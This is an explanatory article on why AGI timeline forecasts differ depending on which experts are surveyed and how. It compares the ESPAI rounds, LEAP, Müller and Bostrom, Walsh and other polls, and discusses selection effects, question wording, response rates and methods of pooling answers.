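# How the choice of who counts as an expert shifts AGI timeline estimates

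## What a timeline survey measures and why the groups asked matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual work. Nobody can directly measure how far off it is, so researchers often ask people to estimate when it will arrive, using surveys, standing panels or forecasting tournaments. Together, these methods are called timeline elicitation. Researchers have surveyed AI experts since at least 2009, and the experts' answers still range from the next year or two into the next century.

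For its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in October 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk-based occupation. The median answer was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who earned that title through high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*,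 2026).

Specialists Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. The term means, roughly, that a company forced to choose would keep its automated researchers over the best human researchers in the world. This milestone is narrower than AGI, but that can't explain the whole gap, because they also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

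### A forecast is a curve, and the median year is one point on it

People who think carefully about when AGI will arrive usually have a probability for each year rather than a single date in mind: a small chance that it comes by 2030, a larger one by 2040, and so on. Let P(t) be the probability that AGI has arrived by year t. P(t) never falls as t increases, and it levels off below 100% for anyone who thinks AGI may never come. The median year is the t at which P(t) reaches 50%.

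The median alone leaves out much of the forecast curve. The 2023 authors' combined forecast already gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so they and the specialists disagree about how likely it is in the next few years, and much less about whether early arrival is possible. The LEAP experts' median answers gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a span of 26 years around their median. For this reason, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends that summaries of such surveys always give two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% years, rather than the median alone.

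The LEAP dates are also conditional. Panelists first gave the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists (the median was 80%), and then gave a date assuming that this happens. Without that assumption, the median year is later. An expert who gave these median answers would reach an overall probability of 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people, but it shows that "2050" and "2047" are not quite comparable with the ESPAI figure.

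It also matters whose median year it is. It can be one person's, as in the specialists' case, or the middle respondent's answer, as in LEAP. It can also come from a pooled distribution, a single curve that analysts build from everyone's answers. Grace and colleagues built theirs by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves. An equal-weighted average like this is the simplest form of linear pool, and it can land far from the middle respondent. If three people give AGI by 2040 chances of 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% and the middle answer is 10%.

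Survey designers usually use two kinds of question to estimate the curve. In a fixed-probabilities question, they name probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and respondents give a year for each. In a fixed-years question, they name future years and respondents give a probability for each.

Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50 would answer a fixed-probabilities question with 5, 20 and 50 years. In ESPAI's fixed-years version, respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years. Assuming straight lines between the three original points, the same person should answer about 23%, 50% and 77%. The two sets of numbers look different, but they express the same belief, with the same median year.

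Real respondents are less consistent. The figures 5, 20 and 50 are the median answers, as tabulated by Adamczewski, from the half of the 2023 sample that saw the fixed-probabilities version. The other half, randomly assigned to the fixed-years version, gave median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. The 50% point was therefore 20 years away for the first group and 40 years away for the second.

ESPAI also included a second description of human-level AI, full automation of labor (FAOL), which is the point at which machines could do every occupation's work better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, FAOL and HLMI should arrive at about the same time. The pooled median year for FAOL was 2116.

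### Who can answer, and who does

Every survey starts from a sample frame, the list or rule that determines who can be invited. The 2023 survey's frame was everyone who had published a paper at any of six venues in 2022, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports finding email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. Such a frame includes a doctoral student with one accepted paper but excludes an engineer who trains the largest models at a company and publishes nothing, and an economist who studies automation. Both choices are reasonable, but each shifts the survey's estimate by an amount nobody knows beforehand.

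The AI Impacts survey received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses on its list. Such a low response rate leaves room for non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Suppose half of those who replied expect HLMI by 2045. That half makes up 7.5% of everyone invited. The 85% who didn't reply could add anything from zero to 85 percentage points, so without further evidence the true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The extremes are implausible, and Grace and colleagues looked for signs of a large bias and found none. Outside evidence of that kind narrows the range, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not.

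Self-selection also happens well before anyone is invited to take a survey. People who think AGI is near have more reason to found or join an AI company, or to answer questions about AI on a forecasting site. Surveys of these groups therefore partly measure the beliefs that led people into them.

### Three things "expert" can mean

AGI has not arrived yet, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly, and "expert" has to mean someone with expertise in something related. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". The groups differ because three different qualifications can make someone count as an expert.

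One kind of relevant expertise is knowledge of the technology. People who build and study AI systems know which technical problems have been solved and which remain. But a researcher can publish for years on one type of algorithm without forming a view of where the whole field is going. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and only 7.6% of them reported having thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

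Skill at forecasting is another kind of expertise. Superforecasters have shown that they can turn scattered evidence into well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Their record comes mostly from forecasting political and economic events a few months or years ahead. It is unclear whether the skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away, and many superforecasters know little about AI.

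The leaders and staff of AI companies can see unreleased models before anyone else does, which matters a lot when the field moves quickly. They also raise money on the promise of those models, so the dates they publicly give for AGI are hard to take at face value.

Few people have all of these qualifications, and people with different ones make different errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found superforecasters much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow and company leaders slightly too fast. Some people combine two of the three qualifications. 80,000 Hours points to Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional forecasting record that has also studied AI closely. One of its leaders, Eli Lifland, is the first-named author of the 2027 forecast. But people who choose to study AI that closely tend to be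 those who already thought it important, so it is hard to say how much their early dates reflect their knowledge and how much they reflect this selection effect.

### Five ways in which two surveys can differ

Two surveys can give different dates because of who was asked, who replied, what the question was, when people answered, or how the analysts pooled the answers. The three forecasts from the start of this section differ in all five ways.

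| | Grace and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute | Lifland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Authors at six AI venues | AI experts and superforecasters | Six specialist forecasters |
| Who replied | 15% of working addresses | Members of a recurring panel | The authors themselves |
| Question | Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI better than strong professionals at non-physical work, if the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | Superhuman AI researcher, if no substantial deliberate slowdown |
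| Date | October 2023 | April–May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Pooling | Average of individual curves | Middle answer in each group | None |

The gap between any two columns is the sum of up to five effects, and that one number is not enough to work out the size of each. The effects may also depend on each other. For instance, a change of wording might move conference authors' estimates more than superforecasters'.

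A small gap between two surveys' dates is as hard to interpret as a large one. The LEAP experts' date of 2050 is only three years later than the ESPAI figure of 2047, but three differences between the surveys should have made it earlier. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make the milestone easier to reach. Its dates also assume that AGI comes this century. And its panelists answered two and a half years later, after a period in which, according to 80,000 Hours, every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates. Something else must have pushed the LEAP date later. It may be the inclusion of economists and policy researchers on the panel, the method of pooling, or the requirement that half the panel agree, but the two dates alone are not enough to tell which.

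Differences of definition, too, explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, separates the moment when a capability first exists from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. But the review also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

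### What each kind of study can isolate

To isolate the effect of the choice of group, researchers have to give several groups the same questionnaire at about the same time and pool the answers in the same way. LEAP does this, so the three-year gap between its experts and its superforecasters is better evidence of that effect than the twenty-year gap between the 2023 authors and the 2027 specialists, which may also reflect differences in question, date or pooling. Even LEAP's gap depends partly on who in each group agreed to take part. Researchers can also split the respondents to one survey by seniority, field or country of study. This keeps the question and the date the same, but these traits are correlated with others, so a difference between senior and junior authors may not be caused by seniority.

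Experiments on wording isolate the effect of how a question is phrased. Researchers draw all respondents from the same pool and randomly assign each person to one of two versions, so the two halves should differ in nothing else that matters. No comparison between groups can isolate the effect of group membership as well, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be superforecasters.

Repeated surveys isolate the effect of when people are asked only if the sampling frame and the pattern of replies stay the same, which they do not always do. AI Impacts expanded its sample from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023, so Grace and colleagues had to check whether researchers from the original two venues answered much like the full sample, and found that they did. A panel that surveys the same people each time avoids this problem, though some of them drop out.

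Reanalyzing a single set of answers can isolate the effect of pooling if the analyst changes one thing at a time. Adamczewski's preferred treatment of the 2023 data gives a median year of 2073, compared with the published HLMI figure of 2047 from the same respondents. He used the middle curve instead of the average, but he also merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations, so the 26-year difference is not due to pooling alone. Researchers can also compare respondents with non-respondents on observable traits such as citation counts, but they can't learn the opinions of people who never answered.

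Interviews with company leaders, analysts' reports and specialists' own forecasts do not isolate any of the five. Each uses its own definition and date, and usually has no sampling frame. They are also almost the only evidence of what people who have seen unreleased systems believe. Comparing old forecasts with events can help judge which group deserves more weight, but it does not explain the size of the gaps between groups.

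## Early surveys that asked several groups the same question

Before 2012, polls about human-level AI mostly covered one small group each, and each poll used its own wording. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013, so differences between the groups' answers can't come from the question. The computer scientist Toby Walsh repeated their main question in 2017 with AI researchers, roboticists and readers of a news site. Both surveys are too old to be much use for predicting when AGI will arrive, but they show roughly how far the estimated date can move when different groups answer the same question.

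### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Two of the groups came from events that Müller and Bostrom had run or hosted. One was the 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, whom they emailed more than a year later. The other was the 111 people at a pair of AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, who heard about the poll there and received it about ten days later. The remaining two groups were mostly strangers to them. They reached the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, through its mailing list, and looked up addresses for the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

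They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to match or beat a typical person in most lines of work. ESPAI later used the same name for a much harder milestone. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and they gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

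| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% median | 50% median | 90% median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

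The groups gave similar dates for a 10% chance, with medians within four years of each other, but their medians spanned ten years at 50% and 28 years at 90%. The overall median for a 50% chance is 2040, the same as the AGI group's and ten years earlier than the most cited authors'. AGI conference-goers made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, so weighting the groups differently could give a later overall median.

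Müller and Bostrom also report means, which are decades later than the medians. The mean for all respondents at the 50% mark is 2081. The answer options ran from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only pull the mean later. If one of 29 respondents changed an answer from 2060 to 3000, the mean would move 32 years later, but a median of 2050 would stay the same.

The median estimate for HLMI was ten years earlier among AGI conference-goers than among the most cited authors, but the two groups' means were almost the same, at 2073 and 2072. The medians are the better guide because a few very late answers largely determine each mean. Still, the ten-year gap is not a very firm finding, since it disappears when the means are compared instead.

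A smaller problem with the medians is that Müller and Bostrom left out everyone who ticked "never". Only seven people ticked it at the 50% mark, but 28 did at the 90% mark, a sixth of the sample. Counting those 28 as very late answers would move the 90% median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, somewhat later than the published 2075.

### How little these surveys reveal about philosophers

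The 2048 figure comes from the Thessaloniki conference participants, a mixed group of theorists who are the closest this survey comes to a sample of philosophers. Müller and Bostrom describe them as mostly theory-minded people who do little technical work and often distrust large claims about progress in AI. Only 20 of the survey's 170 respondents gave philosophy as their home discipline, so even if all 20 came from Thessaloniki, they would make up less than half of that group's 43 replies.

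Some of the strongest sceptics may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the conference and a long-standing critic of AI, refused: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 11 non-respondents from the conference and 17 from the list of most cited authors, and three answered. The one from the conference gave later dates than the group's medians, and the two cited authors gave earlier ones. Three extra answers are too few to show whether Dreyfus was typical of those who declined.

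An earlier poll did record which respondents were philosophers. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms at an Oxford conference in January 2011, from about 41% of those present. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks by 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom compared fields on several questions, such as who would build such a machine and what the consequences would be, and found no significant differences. They concluded that people's views "did not link strongly to their formal background". But the comparisons they list don't include the dates, and they give no separate median year for the philosophers, who numbered only six, too few for a median to mean much.

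The most recent survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), asked 67 people in early 2025 when computer systems with subjective experience would exist, a different milestone from AGI. The median probability that such systems would exist by 2040 was 35% in a combined group of 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 50% among AI research and policy specialists, 50.5% among researchers on digital minds, and 15% among seven professional forecasters.

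Those figures are not AGI timelines. A philosopher may expect AGI in 2030 and still doubt that any computer will ever feel anything, and most of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The group labels also don't isolate philosophers, since a philosopher who specializes in digital minds could have been in the digital minds group. None of these three surveys provides a median AGI date for philosophers, and the 2048 forecast is the Thessaloniki group's.

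### Walsh's researchers and readers

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) doubted that Müller and Bostrom's estimate of 2040 represented the field. By his count, only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and the largest and keenest group came from the AGI conferences. AGI was then a small specialty, while much other AI research aimed at particular tasks such as interpreting mammograms. Walsh suggested that people who work on general intelligence are predisposed to expect it early, and he predicted that researchers in the rest of AI and in robotics would give later dates.

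He tested this in January and February 2017, using Müller and Bostrom's definition and the same three probabilities. His AI group consisted of authors from two leading AI conferences, and his robotics group consisted of authors from a leading robotics conference and fellows of a professional society. The third group consisted of readers of *The Conversation*, a site that publishes news and commentary from universities, who followed a link in an article.

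| Group | Replies | 10% median | 50% median | 90% median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The AI researchers' median was 2061 and the roboticists' was 2065. (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, swap the two in their summary.) The four-year difference hardly matters, because Walsh offered only a short list of dates, with nothing between 2050 and 2075, and estimated the medians by interpolation. The 90% figures for both expert groups are even less reliable, because they fall after 2100, the last date on his list. They therefore depend on the date he assigned to the answer "after 2100", which he doesn't give.

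As Walsh predicted, both expert groups gave dates more than 20 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but his explanation accounts for at most about ten years of that gap. Without the AGI conference-goers, Müller and Bostrom's medians are 2048, 2050 and 2050. Walsh's AI researchers gave a date eleven years later than the most cited authors did, though neither group specialized in AGI. Several differences between the two surveys could have contributed to those eleven years. Walsh asked four years later, sampled conference authors instead of the most cited, offered fewer dates, and had everyone judge whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation before answering the HLMI question.

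The gap between researchers and readers is better evidence because all three groups answered the same questions in the same weeks. Readers' date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 22 years earlier than AI researchers' and 26 years earlier than roboticists'. This gap also fits the answers about jobs. On average, readers judged 36.5 of the 70 occupations to be at risk, compared with 31.1 for AI researchers and 29.0 for roboticists, and people who listed more occupations tended to give earlier dates for HLMI.

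The readers came to the survey through an article about an AI program beating top poker players, which also discussed the automation of jobs. Walsh drew his experts from lists of authors and fellows, and they did not have to read the article first. Some of the 22-year difference may come from the article, or from the kind of reader who clicks through to a survey on automation. The readers were also not typical of the public, since 85% had a university degree.

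### Three polls with questions of their own

Other surveys from this period often appear beside these two, although each used its own wording. The closest to Walsh's concern polled only AGI specialists. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in 2009, all but four of them active AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median years for a machine passing the Turing test, which requires passing for a human in conversation, as 2020, 2040 and 2075 at the three usual probabilities. The 50% medians were 2030 for third-grade abilities and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

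*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the same survey, compares its results with a 2006 poll at a conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research, where most researchers did not work on AGI. In that poll, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". Some of the large apparent gap between specialists and other researchers, though nobody can say how much, must come from the question, because the 2006 poll asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is far more than holding a convincing conversation.

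The AI researcher Oren Etzioni also thought that Bostrom had relied on the wrong people. In March 2016 he polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are researchers with long records of achievement. He asked them when we will achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied, of whom none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

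Etzioni took this as a rebuttal. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the two sets of results agree, and their argument is stronger on the dates. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already placed the 50% date for even human-level machines over 25 years away. Etzioni's top category was so wide that someone who expected those machines in 2050 and superintelligence some years later would have ticked the same box as someone who expected superintelligence in 2300. Etzioni's respondents do look more sceptical in that a quarter answered "never", compared with 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents at the 50% mark and 16.5% at the 90% mark. But Etzioni set a higher bar and named no probability, so it's unclear which of those two figures is the right comparison.

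The earliest date in this group of surveys came from the public. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Their milestone was machines that outperform the median human at almost every economically relevant task. The median answers were a 54% chance within 10 years, 70% within 20 and 88% within 50. Zhang and Dafoe averaged the respondents' individual probability curves and got a median year of 2026. The same method gave 2061 for the machine learning researchers in the 2016 round of ESPAI, but that survey used a stricter definition.

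Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the definition explains this 35-year gap, because the gap is too big and because an earlier pilot survey with another definition also produced early dates. The second argument is weak. They describe the pilot as using ESPAI's definition, but the wording they quote is about machines with the intelligence of an average human, which is much less strict than outperforming people at every task. So they never asked the public about the strict definition. Their first argument is more convincing, especially since Walsh found a gap of more than 20 years between researchers and readers when both groups had the same definition.

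In their survey, the 195 of 2,000 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave somewhat later dates than the rest, with the largest difference at 50 years. Their median probability was 50% at 10 years (54% for everyone else), 70% at 20 years (70%) and 73% at 50 years (88%). A general training in computing therefore moved people only slightly towards the more cautious views of AI researchers.

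### Why specialists might expect success soon

AGI specialists gave earlier dates than other AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015), Katja Grace, lead author of the ESPAI reports, considered whether AGI researchers know something others don't or are deluded. She used a collection of public predictions instead of a survey. For those made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

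Grace offers three explanations for the 18-year difference. AGI researchers may be overoptimistic about their own project, as people often are about how long their work will take. They may be closest to the relevant work and see progress that others haven't heard about yet. Or people who already think AGI is near may be more likely to choose to work on it, so the specialists would give earlier dates even if everyone in AI were equally reasonable and well informed.

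A made-up example shows how large an effect the last of these can have. Suppose 900 AI researchers all have the same evidence, and their median years are spread evenly between 2030 and 2090. Of those with dates before 2050, 30% go into AGI research, compared with only 5% of the rest. The AGI field then has 90 early-date people and 30 late-date people, and its median is about 2043. The median of those who stayed outside is about 2063. These career choices alone produce a gap of nearly 20 years, about what Grace found.

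The argument doesn't show that specialists are wrong. If people expect AGI early because they have understood something, the same sorting will gather the best-informed people in the specialty. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says that some bias is very likely and could be as large as the whole gap between the groups, but concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation.

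Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured the gap better. In summer 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint conference on human-level AI, which included the annual AGI meeting. Using the same questionnaire, they got 119 complete responses from the mainstream conferences and 45 from the human-level AI conference. One milestone was a single, broadly capable system that could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, at least as well as a typical human. After adjusting for occupational role, region and gender, they found that attendees at the human-level AI conference predicted a much shorter wait. The coefficient was −0.687, which means about half as many years if their logarithms are natural ones, as is usual.

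The specialists also gave narrower ranges, but probably not because they had better information. For three of the five milestones, the gap between their 10% and 90% years was shorter than the mainstream researchers' gap by almost exactly the same proportion as their median wait. Halving every wait in a mainstream researcher's forecast would produce both results. Grace would expect this pattern if specialists underestimate how long their own project will take. But she points out that the other two explanations lead to similar-looking curves, and she doesn't think the shapes can show which explanation is right.

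Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried a crude check of forecasting skill. They marked everyone who had given a probability of 0% or 100% to any of four near-term events, because no careful forecaster would be so sure. Taking this into account barely changed the gap between conferences. Conference, role, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in people's median forecasts, depending on the milestone, so two researchers at the same conference could easily differ by more than the gap between conferences.

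The selection argument is also harder to support when applied to AI research as a whole. If optimists enter AI, outsiders should give later dates than AI researchers. AI Impacts found that they did, by several decades, but its "other" category contained only six people. In Walsh's survey and in the comparison between the American public and ESPAI, hundreds or thousands of outsiders gave dates decades earlier than researchers did. People outside the field may underestimate the obstacles, and this may outweigh any optimism that draws researchers in. Or the six may have been unusual because they had chosen to make public predictions. In either case, the gap between insiders and outsiders doesn't reliably measure selection, so nobody can use it to correct for selection by adding a fixed number of years.

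None of these studies asked people when they expected AGI before they chose a specialty and again some years later, which researchers would need to do to separate selection from learning. If future AGI researchers already gave early dates as students, selection would explain much of the gap. If their dates changed after they joined the field, they would have learned something from the work or absorbed their colleagues' opinions, and researchers couldn't tell which from a survey alone. Caviola and Saad reported a similar difficulty in 2025, when most of their respondents had ties to communities that take digital minds seriously. They could not tell whether those ties produced the respondents' beliefs or resulted from them.

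## Surveys of machine learning researchers and the differences among them

Most of the early surveys ran only once. AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times since 2016 and, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, has changed the questions very little. The series therefore shows how much one kind of expert's predicted dates change over time. It also shows how much those experts disagree with one another, because everyone in a round answers within the same few weeks.

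ESPAI defines an expert as someone who published at one of a few leading conferences or journals in the previous year. The organisers write to every such author they can find, or to a random half of them, so they can't favour people whose views they already know. This definition still skews the sample towards people who write papers. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with a few in both.

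### How the dates moved between 2016 and 2024

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, which went to 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The 2022 round went to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, and the 2023 round went to all the authors the organisers could reach from those two and four other venues.

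| Round | Replies | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

All the years in the table come from pooled curves. The median year for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months. The implied wait fell from 37 years to 24. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities version, Grace and colleagues found that the average 50% answer, after trimming extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

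Between those two rounds, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, two public letters warning about the dangers of AI drew many signatures, and governments began to discuss regulating it. Any of these could have changed researchers' minds, and the survey can't separate their effects.

Nearer and more concrete milestones moved much less. For the 32 tasks included in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, the median years moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. In the half of the sample given fixed probabilities, the trimmed average for automating truck driving hardly changed, but the one for automating AI research jobs fell by 22 years. Researchers seem to have revised their views mostly about distant, broad milestones, where they had the least evidence.

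The longer trend also depends on which probability and which milestone are compared. The 2023 survey gave a later year for a 10% chance of HLMI than the 2016 survey did. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL median moved 26 years later while the HLMI median barely changed, although the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Some of that movement may be noise, because only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

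The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts posted the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that estimates moved earlier again. Todd notes that the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even the latest round therefore records what researchers believed before they had seen some of the most relevant evidence, and their current estimates may be quite different.

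The ESPAI median moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though both used the same sampling frame, so it is risky to compare surveys from different years as if only the group differed. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an exceptional record, gave a median year of 2043 for AGI. That is 17 years earlier than the AI researchers' median in the 2022 round of ESPAI, but only four years earlier than their median in the 2023 round. Someone who used the 2022 figure would attribute the whole 17-year gap to forecasting skill or some other feature of the team, although most of it disappeared when researchers were surveyed again. The remaining four years could easily come from the two surveys' different definitions.

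### The same rule selects different people each time

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used almost the same sampling frame as ESPAI. Of the 2,652 researchers invited, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, 524 took part. The survey's milestone was slightly easier than ESPAI's, since it required machines to do "every or almost every" task that people can do now. The pooled median was 2060, almost the same as in ESPAI's first two rounds, in 2016 and 2022.

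Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. In this small group, the pooled median moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more cautious. But it does show that the median can stay steady across surveys even if individuals change their opinions, since some may have moved to later dates while newcomers with earlier dates joined the field.

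Respondents to the 2023 survey had worked for a median of five years in the area of AI they knew best, so at least half had entered that area since the 2016 survey. ESPAI's trend therefore combines changes of mind with changes in who publishes. Changes of mind are the more likely explanation for the jump between 2022 and 2023, because the field can't have replaced most of its authors in fourteen months. Separating the two over the seven years from 2016 to 2023 would require following the same people.

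### Adding four venues hardly changed the dates

AI Impacts also recruited from more venues in 2023 than in 2022. It added two broad AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI), a third machine learning conference (ICLR), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. If researchers who published at the new venues had expected HLMI much sooner than the others, adding them could have produced the 13-year drop without anyone changing their mind.

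Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at venues new to the survey. The two groups' median years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed by about three months, and for most individual tasks the difference was less than half a year. The largest differences were 6.3 years for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is small relative to the forecast wait of 93 years, and 4.5 years for beating professional testers at every Atari game.

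This is the best evidence in the series on how much the choice of experts matters within AI research, because both groups answered the same questions in the same weeks. A survey organiser who invites authors from one set of leading AI venues instead of another should expect nearly the same date. The result doesn't extend to people outside those venues. Authors at all six venues have similar training and read many of the same papers, and 529 of the people in the comparison had published in both sets.

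The 2017 paper compared the median of 2057 from its own respondents with Walsh's medians of 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists, and concluded that dates for HLMI are consistent across different groups of experts. It described Walsh's question as almost identical to its own, but Walsh had used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which sets a much lower bar than ESPAI's.

The machine learning authors gave a slightly earlier date for their milestone than Walsh's researchers gave for theirs, even though it was the harder of the two. One explanation is that the machine learning authors expected faster progress and the difference in definitions hid the gap. Another is that respondents in both surveys paid little attention to the exact definition and gave their date for something like "human-level AI", in which case the groups did agree. Two separate surveys can't show which explanation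 is right, so this comparison is much weaker evidence of agreement than the one between venues.

ESPAI also offers some evidence on whether researchers judge their own area differently from the field as a whole. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. For example, if an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another 20 years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, not far from the pooled forecast of 24 years for HLMI. Since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, a straight-line projection is probably too long. Overall, researchers' experience of their own areas pointed to slightly earlier dates than their direct forecasts did.

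### Seniority, citations and employer

Giving more weight to the most experienced or most cited researchers would probably change the dates in ESPAI little. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues regressed each person's median wait for HLMI on citations, years since starting a PhD, gender, region and question format. Neither citations nor seniority predicted the wait. In 2023 they sorted respondents into quarters by time in the field and by citation count, and again found no significant effect on the dates.

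These null results are less precise than the one for venues. In the 2016 regression, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of citations was associated with a predicted wait about 10% shorter, but given the standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 30% shorter to 17% longer. For seniority, the range is from about 15% shorter to 42% longer. The 2023 comparison used only about 200 of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question, so each quarter contained between 36 and 65 people. With groups that small, the comparison could easily miss a difference of a few years between junior and senior researchers.

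Grace and colleagues also checked whether 2023 respondents in industry gave different dates from those in academia, but the only demographic difference they report in HLMI dates is between regions. The industry-academia comparison provides little evidence about the leading AI companies, because it covers only company researchers who publish at the six venues.

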